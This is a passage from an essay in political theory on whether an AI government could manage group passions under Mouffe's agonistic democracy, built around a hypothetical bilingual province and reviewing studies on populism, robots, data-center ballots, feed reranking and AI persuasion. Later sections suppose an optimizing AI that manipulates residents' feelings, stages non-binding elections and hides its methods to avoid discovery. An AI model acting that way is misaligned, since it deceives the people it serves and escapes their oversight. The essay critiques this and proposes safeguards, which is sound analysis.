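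The political theorist Patchen Markell would replace recognition with acknowledgment, which means accepting that we can never be certain who other people are or what they will become. Official recognition tends to do the opposite, because a government has to define a group before it can give the group anything. The resident with one parent from each side would have to choose one. Because of the new policy, a girl among the forty who preferred the majority's language might disappoint her relatives. An AI government could revise its picture of people more often than a ministry does, and it could let them use either language without declaring a group. But the better it became at predicting who the residents were, the more likely it would be to stop asking them, and Markell's point applies even when the predictions are good.

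### Two ways to get the same form

Suppose the AI government calculates that bilingual offices score highest and introduces them overnight. The forty can now read their forms and speak to the clerks. By Fraser's standard, they are much closer to being peers of the sixty at the counter. But nobody in the province has decided anything about them. The rule changed because their unhappiness outweighed their neighbors' irritation, and it would change back if the irritation came to outweigh the unhappiness.

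Now suppose that the two groups argue for a year, and enough of the sixty are persuaded to pass a charter that makes the languages equal and that neither group can repeal alone. An AI system translates the forms and answers routine questions, and a bilingual official hears complaints and can overrule it. Wang and colleagues note that human reviewers often defer to the system they are meant to check, so the official would need enough time and independence to use that power. The forms might be identical to those in the first case, but the forty now have the agreement of some of their neighbors, a right that does not depend on anyone's mood, and a person who has to answer them.

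In the second case, the AI system did not choose the language policy, so it administers the province but does not govern it. The forty would have good reason to prefer that, as long as the sixty were willing to negotiate. If the sixty refused, the computed rule might be the only rule under which the forty got a form they could read.

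## Whether group passions would turn against an AI government

The forty might put up with a computed language rule because they have no better option. Mouffe's displacement claim is that passions without a democratic outlet return as ethnic, religious, nationalist or moral conflict, which gives a reason to doubt that the forty would put up with the rule quietly. Step 5 of the argument also depends on them turning against the AI government and not only against their neighbors.

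### How displacement is supposed to work

Mouffe's main evidence is the right-wing populist parties that were gaining votes when she gave her lecture in 2002, such as Le Pen's in France, the Pim Fortuyn List in the Netherlands and the People's Party in Denmark. She attributes much of their success to the established parties, which had moved towards the center and told voters there was no alternative to free-market globalization. Social democrats had come to speak mainly for the middle classes and treated other groups' demands as outdated. Voters who wanted something different had no camp in ordinary politics to identify with, and the populists gave them one. The populists called their supporters "the people" and set them against the establishment, and usually against foreigners. They also offered hope that things could change. Mouffe thinks this hope was false, but she understands why it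 was appealing when no other party offered any.

In her account, the established parties then made matters worse by condemning the populists morally and refusing to deal with them. These parties had declared the contest between left and right over, but they still needed someone to differ from, and opposing the "extreme right" let them think of themselves as the good democrats. Supporters of the consensus had expected it to end hostility, but it left the parties with opponents they saw as evil rather than as adversaries.

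An AI government would leave people with even less to identify with than these parties did. When politicians claim that there is no alternative, an opponent can embarrass them by proposing one. An AI government would already have compared the alternatives and could publish the scores. Suppose it announces that one official language is worth 100 points to the province and two are worth 60. A teacher who keeps demanding two would seem to want everybody to be worse off, and her neighbors may decide that she is selfish when she only disagrees with them. A welfare calculation could thus turn a political dispute into the kind of moral one Mouffe warns about, though she never discusses such a case.

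### Whether voters leave parties that converge

Spoon and Klüver (2019) tested part of Mouffe's claim in *What explains mainstream party decline across Europe?*, using more than 100,000 vote choices from surveys taken after 30 elections in 16 European countries between 2001 and 2013. They placed the mainstream parties on a left–right scale and measured how widely the parties were spread at each election. When the parties stood closer together, their supporters were more likely to switch to a party outside the mainstream. This held after they allowed for differences between voters, parties and party systems, and when they measured convergence in other ways.

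The result supports the first half of the displacement claim, that people abandon parties that have become alike. It is less secure than you would expect from the number of voters. Everyone voting in the same election faced the same degree of convergence, so the study is really comparing 30 elections, which may also have differed in other ways.

The second half of the claim has less support. Of the voters who switched, 36 percent chose communist parties, 26 percent greens, 14 percent agrarian parties, 13 percent nationalists, 8 percent Eurosceptic or special-issue parties, and 2 percent regional ones. Most switchers chose a party with a distinct program on the economy, the environment or farming. Even if all the nationalist, Eurosceptic, special-issue and regional votes counted as identity politics, they would make up less than a quarter of the total. The data end in 2013, before the nationalist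 Alternative for Germany made the gains in 2017 that Spoon and Klüver mention.

Mouffe could reply that these voters had found the democratic outlet she recommends, so their passions did not need to take an ethnic or religious form. That is fair, but it limits her claim to places without such a party. A province that an AI governed without parties would be one of those places, and none of the 30 elections was held under similar conditions.

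Spoon and Klüver also explain the switching differently from Mouffe. They draw on the economist Anthony Downs's idea that voters support the party closest to their own views, so when the big parties move to the center, voters far from it find that a smaller party represents them better. This is close to the aggregative model that Mouffe rejects. An optimizer could serve such voters without any parties by giving their views due weight. Mouffe's objection would apply only if the switchers had lost an identity as well as a party close to their views, and the survey results fit either possibility.

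Convergence is also only one of many competing explanations for why established parties have come under pressure. Zack Grant, a political scientist at Nuffield College, Oxford, lists the decline of industry, the weakening of social organizations tied to the big parties, the recession of the late 2000s, a backlash against ethnic diversity and international integration, and the internet. *Losing the Middle Ground*, which examines the decline of Europe's social democrats, presents an economic account and a cultural one. In the economic account, working-class voters rejected the political decisions of the New Labour era and left for the radical left and the radical right. In the cultural account, new cultural issues entered the contest between parties. Mouffe could accept the economic account fairly easily, since she blames the same decisions.

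Research on social status is harder to reconcile with her argument. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* (2025) reviews studies suggesting that people become more likely to support the far right when they see their place in society threatened. The threat may be economic, such as a likely fall in living standards, or cultural, such as a change in the roles society values. The core supporters think they have something to lose, and do not necessarily see themselves at the bottom of society.

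The case against an AI government usually features a minority whose demand goes unmet, but meeting the demand could also provoke a revolt. If the system gave the minority's language official status in the province, some of the majority might revolt because they valued being the people whose language the state used and would lose a rank they had always held. Better-defined parties would not necessarily prevent this, since one of them could promise to restore the old order.

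Convergence probably makes established parties lose votes, but there is much less evidence that it produces ethnic or religious conflict by itself. Economic hardship may also explain part of the discontent. An AI government that raised everybody's income would remove that cause, but people would have no opposition to join.

### Whom people might blame

Even if passions do build up, the displacement claim does not show where they would be directed. Suppose the AI government keeps the offices in the majority's language. A woman among the forty learns that the resentment of the sixty tipped the calculation, and she blames the sixty. Her brother blames the system, the company that built it and the officials who keep it running. Their cousin had an operation on time after the system reorganized the hospital, so he trusts it more than he ever trusted a politician and dislikes hearing people attack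 it.

If the woman's reaction spread, the two language groups would become more hostile to each other. If her brother's spread, residents would direct their hostility at the AI and the people behind it. If most residents felt as their cousin does, they might form a shared attachment to the AI, which would become each member's ego ideal, as the leader does in Freud's groups. They would then see the AI's critics as the "they".

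Nobody has lived under an AI government, so nobody has observed these reactions to one. The nearest evidence is about reactions to robots that replace workers, companies that build data centers, and a chatbot that people liked. It can show whom people blame or love when a machine affects their lives, but not how they would behave if a machine made their laws.

### When people blame each other

Some of the best evidence comes from industrial robots. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in western Europe between the late 1990s and 2016. It estimated how exposed each person was to robots from her skills and background, the mix of occupations in her region before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast her country was adopting robots. It did not ask people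 whether a robot had taken their job.

People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, the researchers' employer. That difference is large given that only about 5 percent of the sample supported these parties. In the north of France in 2002, where exposure was especially unequal, the gap between the most and least exposed reached 6.5 points. More exposed people also had worse job prospects and were less satisfied with the government and democracy.

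Here machines did the damage, and some of the people they hurt turned to parties best known for opposing immigration. That resembles displacement, except that the original grievance was economic and did not come from lacking a party to identify with. Anelli and colleagues found that the effect remained after they controlled for nativism, cultural traditionalism, globalization and the feeling that one's status is under threat. Brookings' *Does automation increase support for the far right* cites other scholars who give more weight to fear of losing status. The difference matters for an AI government because it could compensate people for lost wages, but would find it much harder to compensate them for a lost place in society. Colantone is hopeful about compensation for lost wages because firms that adopt robots tend to prosper and could help pay for redistribution.

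In *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz report a similar pattern in people's attitudes. Across 12 studies with 31,581 participants, worry about automation was linked to hostility towards immigrants. Seven of the studies used survey data from the United States and Europe between 1986 and 2017. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for political ideology and other worries about work, such as companies moving jobs overseas. It seemed to be explained partly by competition for jobs and benefits, and partly by a feeling that immigrants threatened the group's values and identity.

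Most of this evidence is correlational, and people who worry about one change may simply worry about others. The last study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, was an experiment. Participants imagined a company that needed to cut costs, either by shrinking some departments or by adopting technology that would do many workers' tasks. They then said what percentage of each kind of worker the company should lay off. Those who read about the new technology chose to lay off a larger share of the immigrants, even though the technology was the reason for the cuts.

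Explaining the true cause may not help. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports three studies by Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT. She gave people evidence that automation threatened jobs far more than immigration or trade did, and their opposition to immigration and trade did not change. Similarly, if an AI government published its full reasoning for the language rule, the forty might understand every step and still blame the sixty, who did supply some of the resentment that entered the calculation.

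### The AI as a common outsider

Robots might also have the opposite effect, by making human groups seem more alike. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) starts from the finding that people treat each other better once they see themselves as members of one larger group. Someone of another religion may seem less foreign when compared with a machine that has no religion and does not eat.

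The six studies had more than 3,300 participants. In one, 599 people rated how they would feel about having someone of another race, religion or sexual orientation, or an immigrant, as their doctor, manager or child's spouse. Half of them also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for the same roles, and this half rated the human groups 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. The difference may reflect contrast more than warmth, since almost any person seems acceptable as a child's spouse when compared with a robot.

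In another study, 729 people acted as treasurer of an imaginary community and handed out bonuses averaging $100. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than white workers. When the community also included robots, the gap was $1.29, too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

The overall effect across the six studies was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the fifth study, 583 people wrote a short essay about the growing robot workforce, something that made them anxious, or their breakfast. Writing about robots led people to identify with more human groups, and those who identified with more groups were less prejudiced, but the robot essay had no overall effect on prejudice. Jackson and colleagues suspect that their new way of measuring identification distracted participants.

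But they also found, in figures from 37 countries, that prejudice had risen most over 42 years in the countries that automated fastest, partly because unemployment had risen there. They suggest that robots may unite people who see them as a separate group, but divide people who see them as a new technology that makes jobs scarcer.

In the treasurer study, the robots were fellow workers and a human divided the money, whereas in the province the AI would divide it. The sixty and the forty might unite against an outsider that treated them both badly. But if the AI gave one group's language priority, they would have reason to compare what each had received, and the favored group would have no grievance to share with the other.

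### Votes against data centers

In 2026, hostility to the companies behind AI influenced American elections. It was directed mainly at data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other internet services. On 3 November, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and sided against development in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). They approved five complete bans. The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for extra reviews.

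CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), based on interviews with thousands of voters, reports that large majorities, including most Republicans, did not want a data center in their own community. Most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and these voters tended to oppose local data centers too, so the opposition seems to concern AI itself as well as noise from the buildings. This is the clearest sign that people can become hostile to AI and those who profit from it, and it appeared while AI companies were promising prosperity.

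However, it also shows that a common opponent can leave old loyalties largely intact. Most Republicans who opposed data centers still voted for Republican candidates, although President Trump had championed the industry. They could vote against a data center and for their own party on the same ballot. If they are a guide, the sixty and the forty could both distrust the AI government and still distrust each other.

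It is less clear that these voters acted from passion in Mouffe's sense. Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida, told Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people kept bringing up utility bills and data centers when he asked about their lives. Wanting lower bills is an ordinary interest, and an optimizer that counted it might never have approved some of the data centers. But activists in mainly Black neighborhoods, who had long fought pollution from other industries, also wanted a say in whether anyone built data centers there. Citizens, not elected officials, had started more than half of the measures. A promise to pay everyone's electricity bill would address the complaint about money but would not give residents that say.

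How much the issue mattered to voters is also uncertain. Over half told CBS News that data centers were a major factor in their choice. Earlier in the year, a Mint editorial noted that Americans ranked AI 29th out of 39 election issues. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a Wisconsin poll in which voters strongly opposed data centers but cared more about the cost of living, immigration and the economy. Voters asked about data centers on election day may call them a major factor without having thought much about them before.

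Companies have begun to offer money to nearby towns, and Mint recommends spreading the gains from AI widely so that people have a stake in its progress. An AI government could share those gains far more thoroughly than any company could. Whether this would reduce opposition depends on how many opponents are like the people worried about their bills and how many are like the activists who want to make the decisions themselves.

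Opponents of the data centers expressed their hostility by collecting signatures, campaigning and voting, and the companies could try again at a later election. This is close to the contest between adversaries that Mouffe recommends. An AI government that decided where to build data centers without a vote would remove this outlet. Her theory predicts that the anger would then take a worse form, but these elections cannot test that prediction because people could vote against the data centers.

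### Attachment to an AI system

People can also become fond of an AI system, rather than hostile to it, and campaign to keep it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Many users protested, some describing the old model as a friend they had lost, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers.

This does not yet make the AI a leader in Freud's sense. Each protester had grown attached to the model through private conversations, without the tie to other members that holds Freud's groups together. A few may have come to feel such a tie once they campaigned together. But they wanted a companion back and were not asking it to govern them, and they could have stopped using it whenever they liked.

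It would be stranger for people to feel affection for a government's AI, since most residents would deal with it through tax forms and hospital appointments. Still, people do become attached to institutions that serve them individually. Many Britons are proud of the National Health Service, although they mostly know it as patients. If an AI government ran the province well for twenty years, its residents might come to feel similar pride in it, as something of theirs that other places lacked. This would answer one doubt about an optimizer, that nobody could identify with it, and the attachment would come from the same welfare the AI measures.

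Such an attachment could also divide the province. Suppose the sixty are fond of the system because it speaks their language, and the forty resent it for the same reason. Supporting the AI would then help mark a person as part of the majority, much as a flag can. If a resident complained about a late tax refund, her neighbors might take it as an attack on them. It would be hard to tell hostility to the AI from hostility between the groups.

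### Prosperity with little opposition

One reason to expect little trouble is that the economy matters so much to voters. The elections that went so badly for data centers were mainly a judgment on President Trump and living costs, according to exit polls published by CBS News (2026). Voters who thought the economy was bad, or that their own finances had worsened in two years, backed the Democrats. Ward found that governing parties in Europe tend to do better when people are more satisfied with their lives. People who judge governments by results might accept an AI that produced good ones. The British participants trusted government more after reading about useful AI, even though they felt less in control, which is a small sign that many people would accept such an AI.

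Some real governments have also combined prosperity with weak opposition for a long time. The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959. The country holds elections, but the opposition has never come close to winning one, and the state limits speech that might stir up hostility between races or religions. Chinese and Malay residents clashed in deadly riots in 1964. Singapore became rich after independence in 1965, and nothing on that scale has happened between the two groups since. If a shortage of political alternatives reliably turned passions into ethnic conflict, Singapore would be a likely place to see it.

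Singapore is uncertain evidence in favor of an optimizer. Its laws against stirring up hostility could hide some resentment as well as prevent it. It also gives official status to Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and English, so its minorities did not need rising incomes to make up for the state ignoring their language. Part of its calm may come from having settled the question of official languages, which divides the province.

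Spain under the dictator Francisco Franco more closely resembles a province that leaves the question open. The regime kept the Basque language out of public offices and allowed no legal opposition. The economy grew very quickly in the 1960s, and the Basque Country was one of the richest regions, yet the separatist group ETA began killing people in 1968. Mouffe's theory fits these events well, since people who could not vote for Basque parties had no democratic outlet.

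Blocked politics explains the later history less well. ETA killed more people in 1980, after Spain had become a democracy and Basque nationalists could stand for election, than in any year of the dictatorship. Catalonia was also rich, and the dictatorship kept its language out of public offices too, but no armed campaign on that scale developed there. Something besides blocked politics must have mattered, perhaps the presence of a small group already willing to kill.

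Two countries are too few to show how the province would behave under an AI government, and both had human rulers whom people could admire, fear or overthrow. But the comparison suggests that the language rule may matter at least as much as the lack of an opposition. An AI government that gave both languages official standing from the start would probably have less trouble with the minority than one that kept the majority's language and relied on higher incomes to make up for it. It would still have to deal with members of the majority who thought they had lost something.

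## Whether an AI government could steer group passions

An AI government could act before the sixty felt that they had lost something. If it could predict that a new language rule would cause resentment, it could weigh that resentment in advance, along with the price of translators, and try to reduce it by influencing the residents' feelings. This is probably the best reply a supporter of AI government could give to Mouffe, because the supporter could accept that passions move people and treat them as one more thing to manage.

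Mouffe's theory supports this reply, because it treats passions as malleable and identities as made. Mihai explains that, in Mouffe's view, a person becomes who she is through a series of identifications, none of which captures her completely. If a party can turn people's anger towards a new object, a system that knew every resident well could perhaps do the same.

But Mouffe also agrees with Spinoza that only a stronger, opposed affect can displace an affect. If she is right, the system would have to make the forty feel a stronger, opposing emotion, and could not calm them with a leaflet about the cost of translators.

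Mouffe would also judge the system by more than whether the province stayed quiet. In her account of a healthy democracy, people choose between real alternatives and accept their opponents as legitimate. The losers must also have had a chance to win the contest. She does not list this last condition separately, but it follows from her view that the contest is about how power is distributed, and that things "could always be otherwise".

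### Whose feelings the system would change

The invented figures used earlier suggest that an optimizer would try to change the feelings of the forty rather than those of the sixty. When the forty felt slighted by one official language and the sixty resented having two, one language won by 40 points to 30. Removing the sixty's resentment would raise the total for two languages to 60 points. Stopping the forty from minding would raise the total for one language to 100, and the system would have fewer people to win over.

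A system that maximized measured welfare would therefore make the minority stop caring about their language rather than make the majority more generous, unless the first was much harder to do. This assumes that one language is more convenient for everybody, as a single standard often is. The system would do this even without bias against the forty, because their attachment to their language would reduce measured welfare more than any other feeling in the province.

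A designer could forbid the system from weakening anyone's attachment to a group and let it reduce only hostility between groups. Most of the real experiments have tried to reduce only this hostility.

### Mixed football teams

In 2014 the Islamic State (ISIS) captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, and its offensive drove about 100,000 Christians into Iraqi Kurdistan. Many of them believed that their Muslim neighbors had been complicit. Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, tested whether playing football together could improve relations between the two groups. She recruited 42 amateur Christian teams for a two-month league and randomly assigned each team either three extra Muslim players, who had also fled ISIS, or three extra Christian players.

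The leagues largely met the conditions under which psychologists expect contact between groups to reduce prejudice. Teammates had to cooperate towards a shared goal and played as equals, and local Christian leaders supported the project.

Christians with Muslim teammates treated the Muslims they met through the league better than Christians without Muslim teammates did. They were 13 percentage points more likely to say they would not mind joining a mixed team the next season, and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims every week. Some teams had recruited new Muslim players themselves, so the mixed training was not just a habit of playing with the same people.

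Mousa found no detectable change in how Christian players with Muslim teammates treated Muslim strangers. She gave every player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a 40-minute drive away, and invited them to a mixed evening of dinner and dancing. Those with Muslim teammates were not detectably more likely to use the voucher or come to the dinner. They were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbors, and they blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as before. Mousa points out that driving to Mosul takes more fuel and causes more anxiety than voting for a fellow player. Players on successful mixed teams did become more tolerant of strangers, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

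Contact between groups looks like a good policy for an AI government, but its reach is limited. Putting majority and minority speakers in the same football teams would probably help them get on better. However, the dispute over the tax office is mostly between strangers, and a man who likes his minority-speaking goalkeeper may still object to paying for bilingual forms.

One effect did go beyond the pitch. The players with Muslim teammates agreed more strongly, by 0.43 standard deviations, that Iraqis should see themselves as Iraqis first and that dividing the country into ethnic and religious groups is arbitrary. This is welcome after a war. In the province it could work against the forty, because a majority speaker who thinks the division between the groups is arbitrary can use that view to argue for one official language.

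The football league also fits only part of Mouffe's account. The players accepted their opponents, and matches between all-Christian and mixed teams produced no more yellow and red cards than other matches. But nobody had to choose between political alternatives, and no result changed anyone's rights. Mixed teams might build the common bond that adversaries need, but would not give them political alternatives to contest.

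### A calmer feed

An AI government could try to steer group passions by reordering what people read online, which is cheaper than organizing football leagues. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) turned social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into an objective for ranking posts. The algorithm treats animosity as a quantity to reduce, so it is a small working example of what the optimizer's supporters have in mind.

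Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested such a method on real feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer before the 2024 election. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which scored political posts on eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four of them. After three days without changes, the extension for a week moved hostile posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

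The researchers asked participants to rate their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised ratings by 2.1 degrees, and seeing more lowered them by 2.5. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in American party feeling. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, calls the effect meaningful despite its size. The true warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Participants also felt less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, but these effects had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

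That survey came a day after the experiment ended, so it cannot show whether the warmth lasted. Piccardi and colleagues reply that a platform could keep the new order of posts in place. An AI government could do this too, but nobody knows whether a year of it would increase the two-degree gain or whether people would get used to the calmer feed.

A friendlier feed might help the province's residents accept each other as legitimate opponents, but its measure of hostility could also count legitimate opposition. One of the eight signs is opposition to cooperation between the parties, and in an exploratory analysis, people who saw more such posts felt colder towards the other side. For Mouffe, refusing to compromise is normal behavior for an adversary. If a teacher among the forty writes that she will accept nothing less than bilingual counters, she opposes cooperation on that question without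 being anyone's enemy. Her post would be protected if it showed only that sign, because the threshold is four. But an optimizer that cared only about warmth between the groups would have a reason to lower the threshold, and residents would then see less from the people who most wanted a contest.

### Arguing with each resident

An AI government could also try to change residents' opinions in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people comparing how well AI systems and skilled humans do this. In the main experiments, people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again.

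The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They had helped choose the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans.

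The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied. They wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Human persuaders were also no more persuasive when they relied on stories, values or careful listening than when they relied on facts. These findings are some evidence against Mouffe's view that feeling and identity matter more in politics than argument.

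When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Mouffe could say that argument had changed people's answers without changing what they identified with, but ordinary forgetting would explain the decline equally well. In either case, an AI government would have an advantage over a campaigner, because it could raise the subject again every time a resident filed a form. Hackenburg and colleagues think the practical importance of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk to AI.

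The opinions in these experiments were about public policy, and the participants had volunteered for paid conversations with strangers. It would probably be harder to persuade one of the forty, who could end the chat, that her language doesn't belong in the tax office.

Accuracy is a greater worry, because people could hardly tell which persuaders had made false claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The designer therefore could not rely on the residents to reject the system's false claims and would have to build honesty in. Even an honest system might mislead the forty by choosing which truths to mention.

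Even an honest persuader would fail Mouffe's conditions if it argued for only one policy, because the forty would face an opponent with unlimited time and no equally able rival. The system could argue each side's case to the other, which would be closer to a campaign, but then its persuasion would not reliably produce the highest-scoring result.

### Contests with nothing at stake

The AI government might direct the residents' passions into harmless activities without trying to change the passions themselves. In *The Moral Equivalent of War*, the American philosopher William James (1910) argued that military feelings are too deeply rooted for people to give up until they have better substitutes than the rise and fall of nations in politics and trade. He asked whether Americans would vote to replace the Civil War in their history with a peaceful transition, and he thought the modern attitude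 to war was paradoxical.

James's substitute for war was work. The Spectator's *The Military Spirit and Pragmatism*, an early review, quotes his proposal to conscript all young people for some years into an "army enlisted against nature". The rich would share the hardship, which would make it less unfair that some people have nothing but toil while others have an easy life. James also warned that a lasting peace could not rest on pleasure alone. A government that aimed only at life satisfaction might overlook people's desire to be needed and to endure things together.

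Taggart (2015), in *William James on “The Moral Equivalent of War”*, admires James's question but calls his answer, a war on nature, daft because such a war has meant building at the expense of the living world. Young people could just as well plant forests or look after the old. In the province, a year of shared work would resemble Mousa's mixed teams because the two groups would cooperate as equals towards one goal. The work might bring them closer, but it would not replace a political contest because they would have no human opponents.

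Sport does supply opponents, and either side can win. Taggart doubts that even boxing or rugby develops the right martial virtues, but an AI government would need only an outlet for rivalry. Sport might be enough for residents who mainly enjoy taking sides, but not for a woman who wants a tax form she can read, because the result of a match would not change the form. The system would also have to choose the teams carefully, because a yearly match between a minority club and a majority club would renew the old division.

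Non-binding elections come closest to imitating politics. The system could let parties campaign on the language question, count the votes in public and then choose the policy with the highest welfare score. If the residents knew this, the election would amount to an opinion poll. Mouffe quotes a slogan of the Indignados, the Spanish protest movement, that fits the residents' position: "we have a vote but we do not have a voice".

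If the residents did not know, the arrangement might work until the forty persuaded enough of the sixty to win. The system would then have to keep the offices in one language and be found out, or accept the result and let the ballot decide. A cleverer system might hold real votes on small matters, such as the color of the signs, and keep the language of the offices off the ballot. Either side could win these votes, but the system would still decide what the residents could vote on.

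### Steering for the sake of peace

On a common understanding, influence is manipulative when it bypasses people's judgment, whatever its purpose. A supporter of the AI government could say that all this is harmless if it prevents violence. Preventing violence may excuse manipulation, as it might excuse lying to a gunman, but the influence is still manipulative.

Mousa's project was open with its players. The organizers told them that building a community was one of the league's aims and that the extra players might not be Christian, and contact still changed how they behaved. The feed experiment is harder to judge. Its participants agreed to take part and installed the extension, but the researchers told them only the essentials about its purpose, and 74 percent noticed no effect on their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they had removed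 no posts, partly because of concerns about censorship. Every feed also has to put posts in some order, and Piccardi and colleagues suspect that ordinary ranking already spreads hostile political posts, because political posts attract more engagement than others. Reordering a feed to undo this seems less troubling than reordering a neutral feed would be, if one existed.

No experiment shows how residents would react on learning that their government had been managing their feelings. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so people may not mind the source of an argument very much. But a reader can inspect an argument, unlike hidden control over everything she reads. The forty would have a particular reason for anger if they found out that the system had pushed down posts about rude clerks, because they would conclude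 that it had treated their complaint as the problem.

Counting this anger too would not make the optimizer honest. Suppose ending the forty's hurt adds 60 points to the total, and discovery would take 2 points from the total for each of the hundred residents. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected loss is 20 points, and the system goes ahead. Halving that chance would save another 10 points, so the system would have a reason to hide its methods better. A designer could prevent this by allowing only methods that the system has announced in advance. Residents could then object to a method, campaign against it and perhaps stop it, which would bring political argument back into the province.

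Mouffe cannot object to steering as such, because she wants left-wing parties to "mobilize common affects" and construct a new "people" around equality, which means trying to change how people feel and who they think they are. But her parties have rivals, and a single AI government in a province would have none. With rival parties, a voter who dislikes what one party is doing to her neighbors can join another that is trying to do the opposite, and she can see both at work.

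### Parties choose the aims, the system carries them out

Suppose instead that the residents elect a council, and the parties fight over aims, including whether the two languages should have equal standing. The AI system takes the winning aim as its objective and works out how many translators to hire, which offices to change first and how to keep the queues short. The forty could win if they found allies, and they could try again if they lost.

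This satisfies Mouffe's conditions much better than steering does, but a supporter of welfare-maximizing AI would have to give up a lot to accept it. The voters might choose an aim that left them worse off, as most French respondents would have done by rejecting a carbon tax that would have paid them. The system could warn them and publish its estimates, but it could not overrule them. The supporter would also be conceding one of Mouffe's main claims, that choosing between conflicting aims is not a technical problem.

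She would still doubt that aims can be separated so cleanly from means, because she expects adversaries to disagree about how to implement their shared values as well as about what those values mean. If the council votes for equal standing, the system could put a bilingual clerk in every office, open a minority-language counter on Tuesdays or give everybody a translation app. The app would probably be cheapest, but some of the forty would say that it makes them bring their own interpreter while the sixty just walk up to the desk. The choice of means would then reopen the dispute about the aim.

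The system could refer such choices back to the council, but it would have to identify them, and for Mouffe what counts as political keeps changing. A better safeguard would be to let residents refer decisions themselves. If any ten of them could force a council vote on a decision that the system had treated as technical, the forty could bring up the app without first proving that it was a political matter. This would make government slower, and the sixty could still outvote the forty.

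The council would also have to keep the system out of election campaigns. If the AI that runs the tax office also discussed politics with every resident, it could lead them towards whichever aims were easiest to carry out. The council might instead give each party an equally capable AI to argue its case. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access would not remove the danger, because the companies supplying these AIs could still decide which positions the AIs will argue for.
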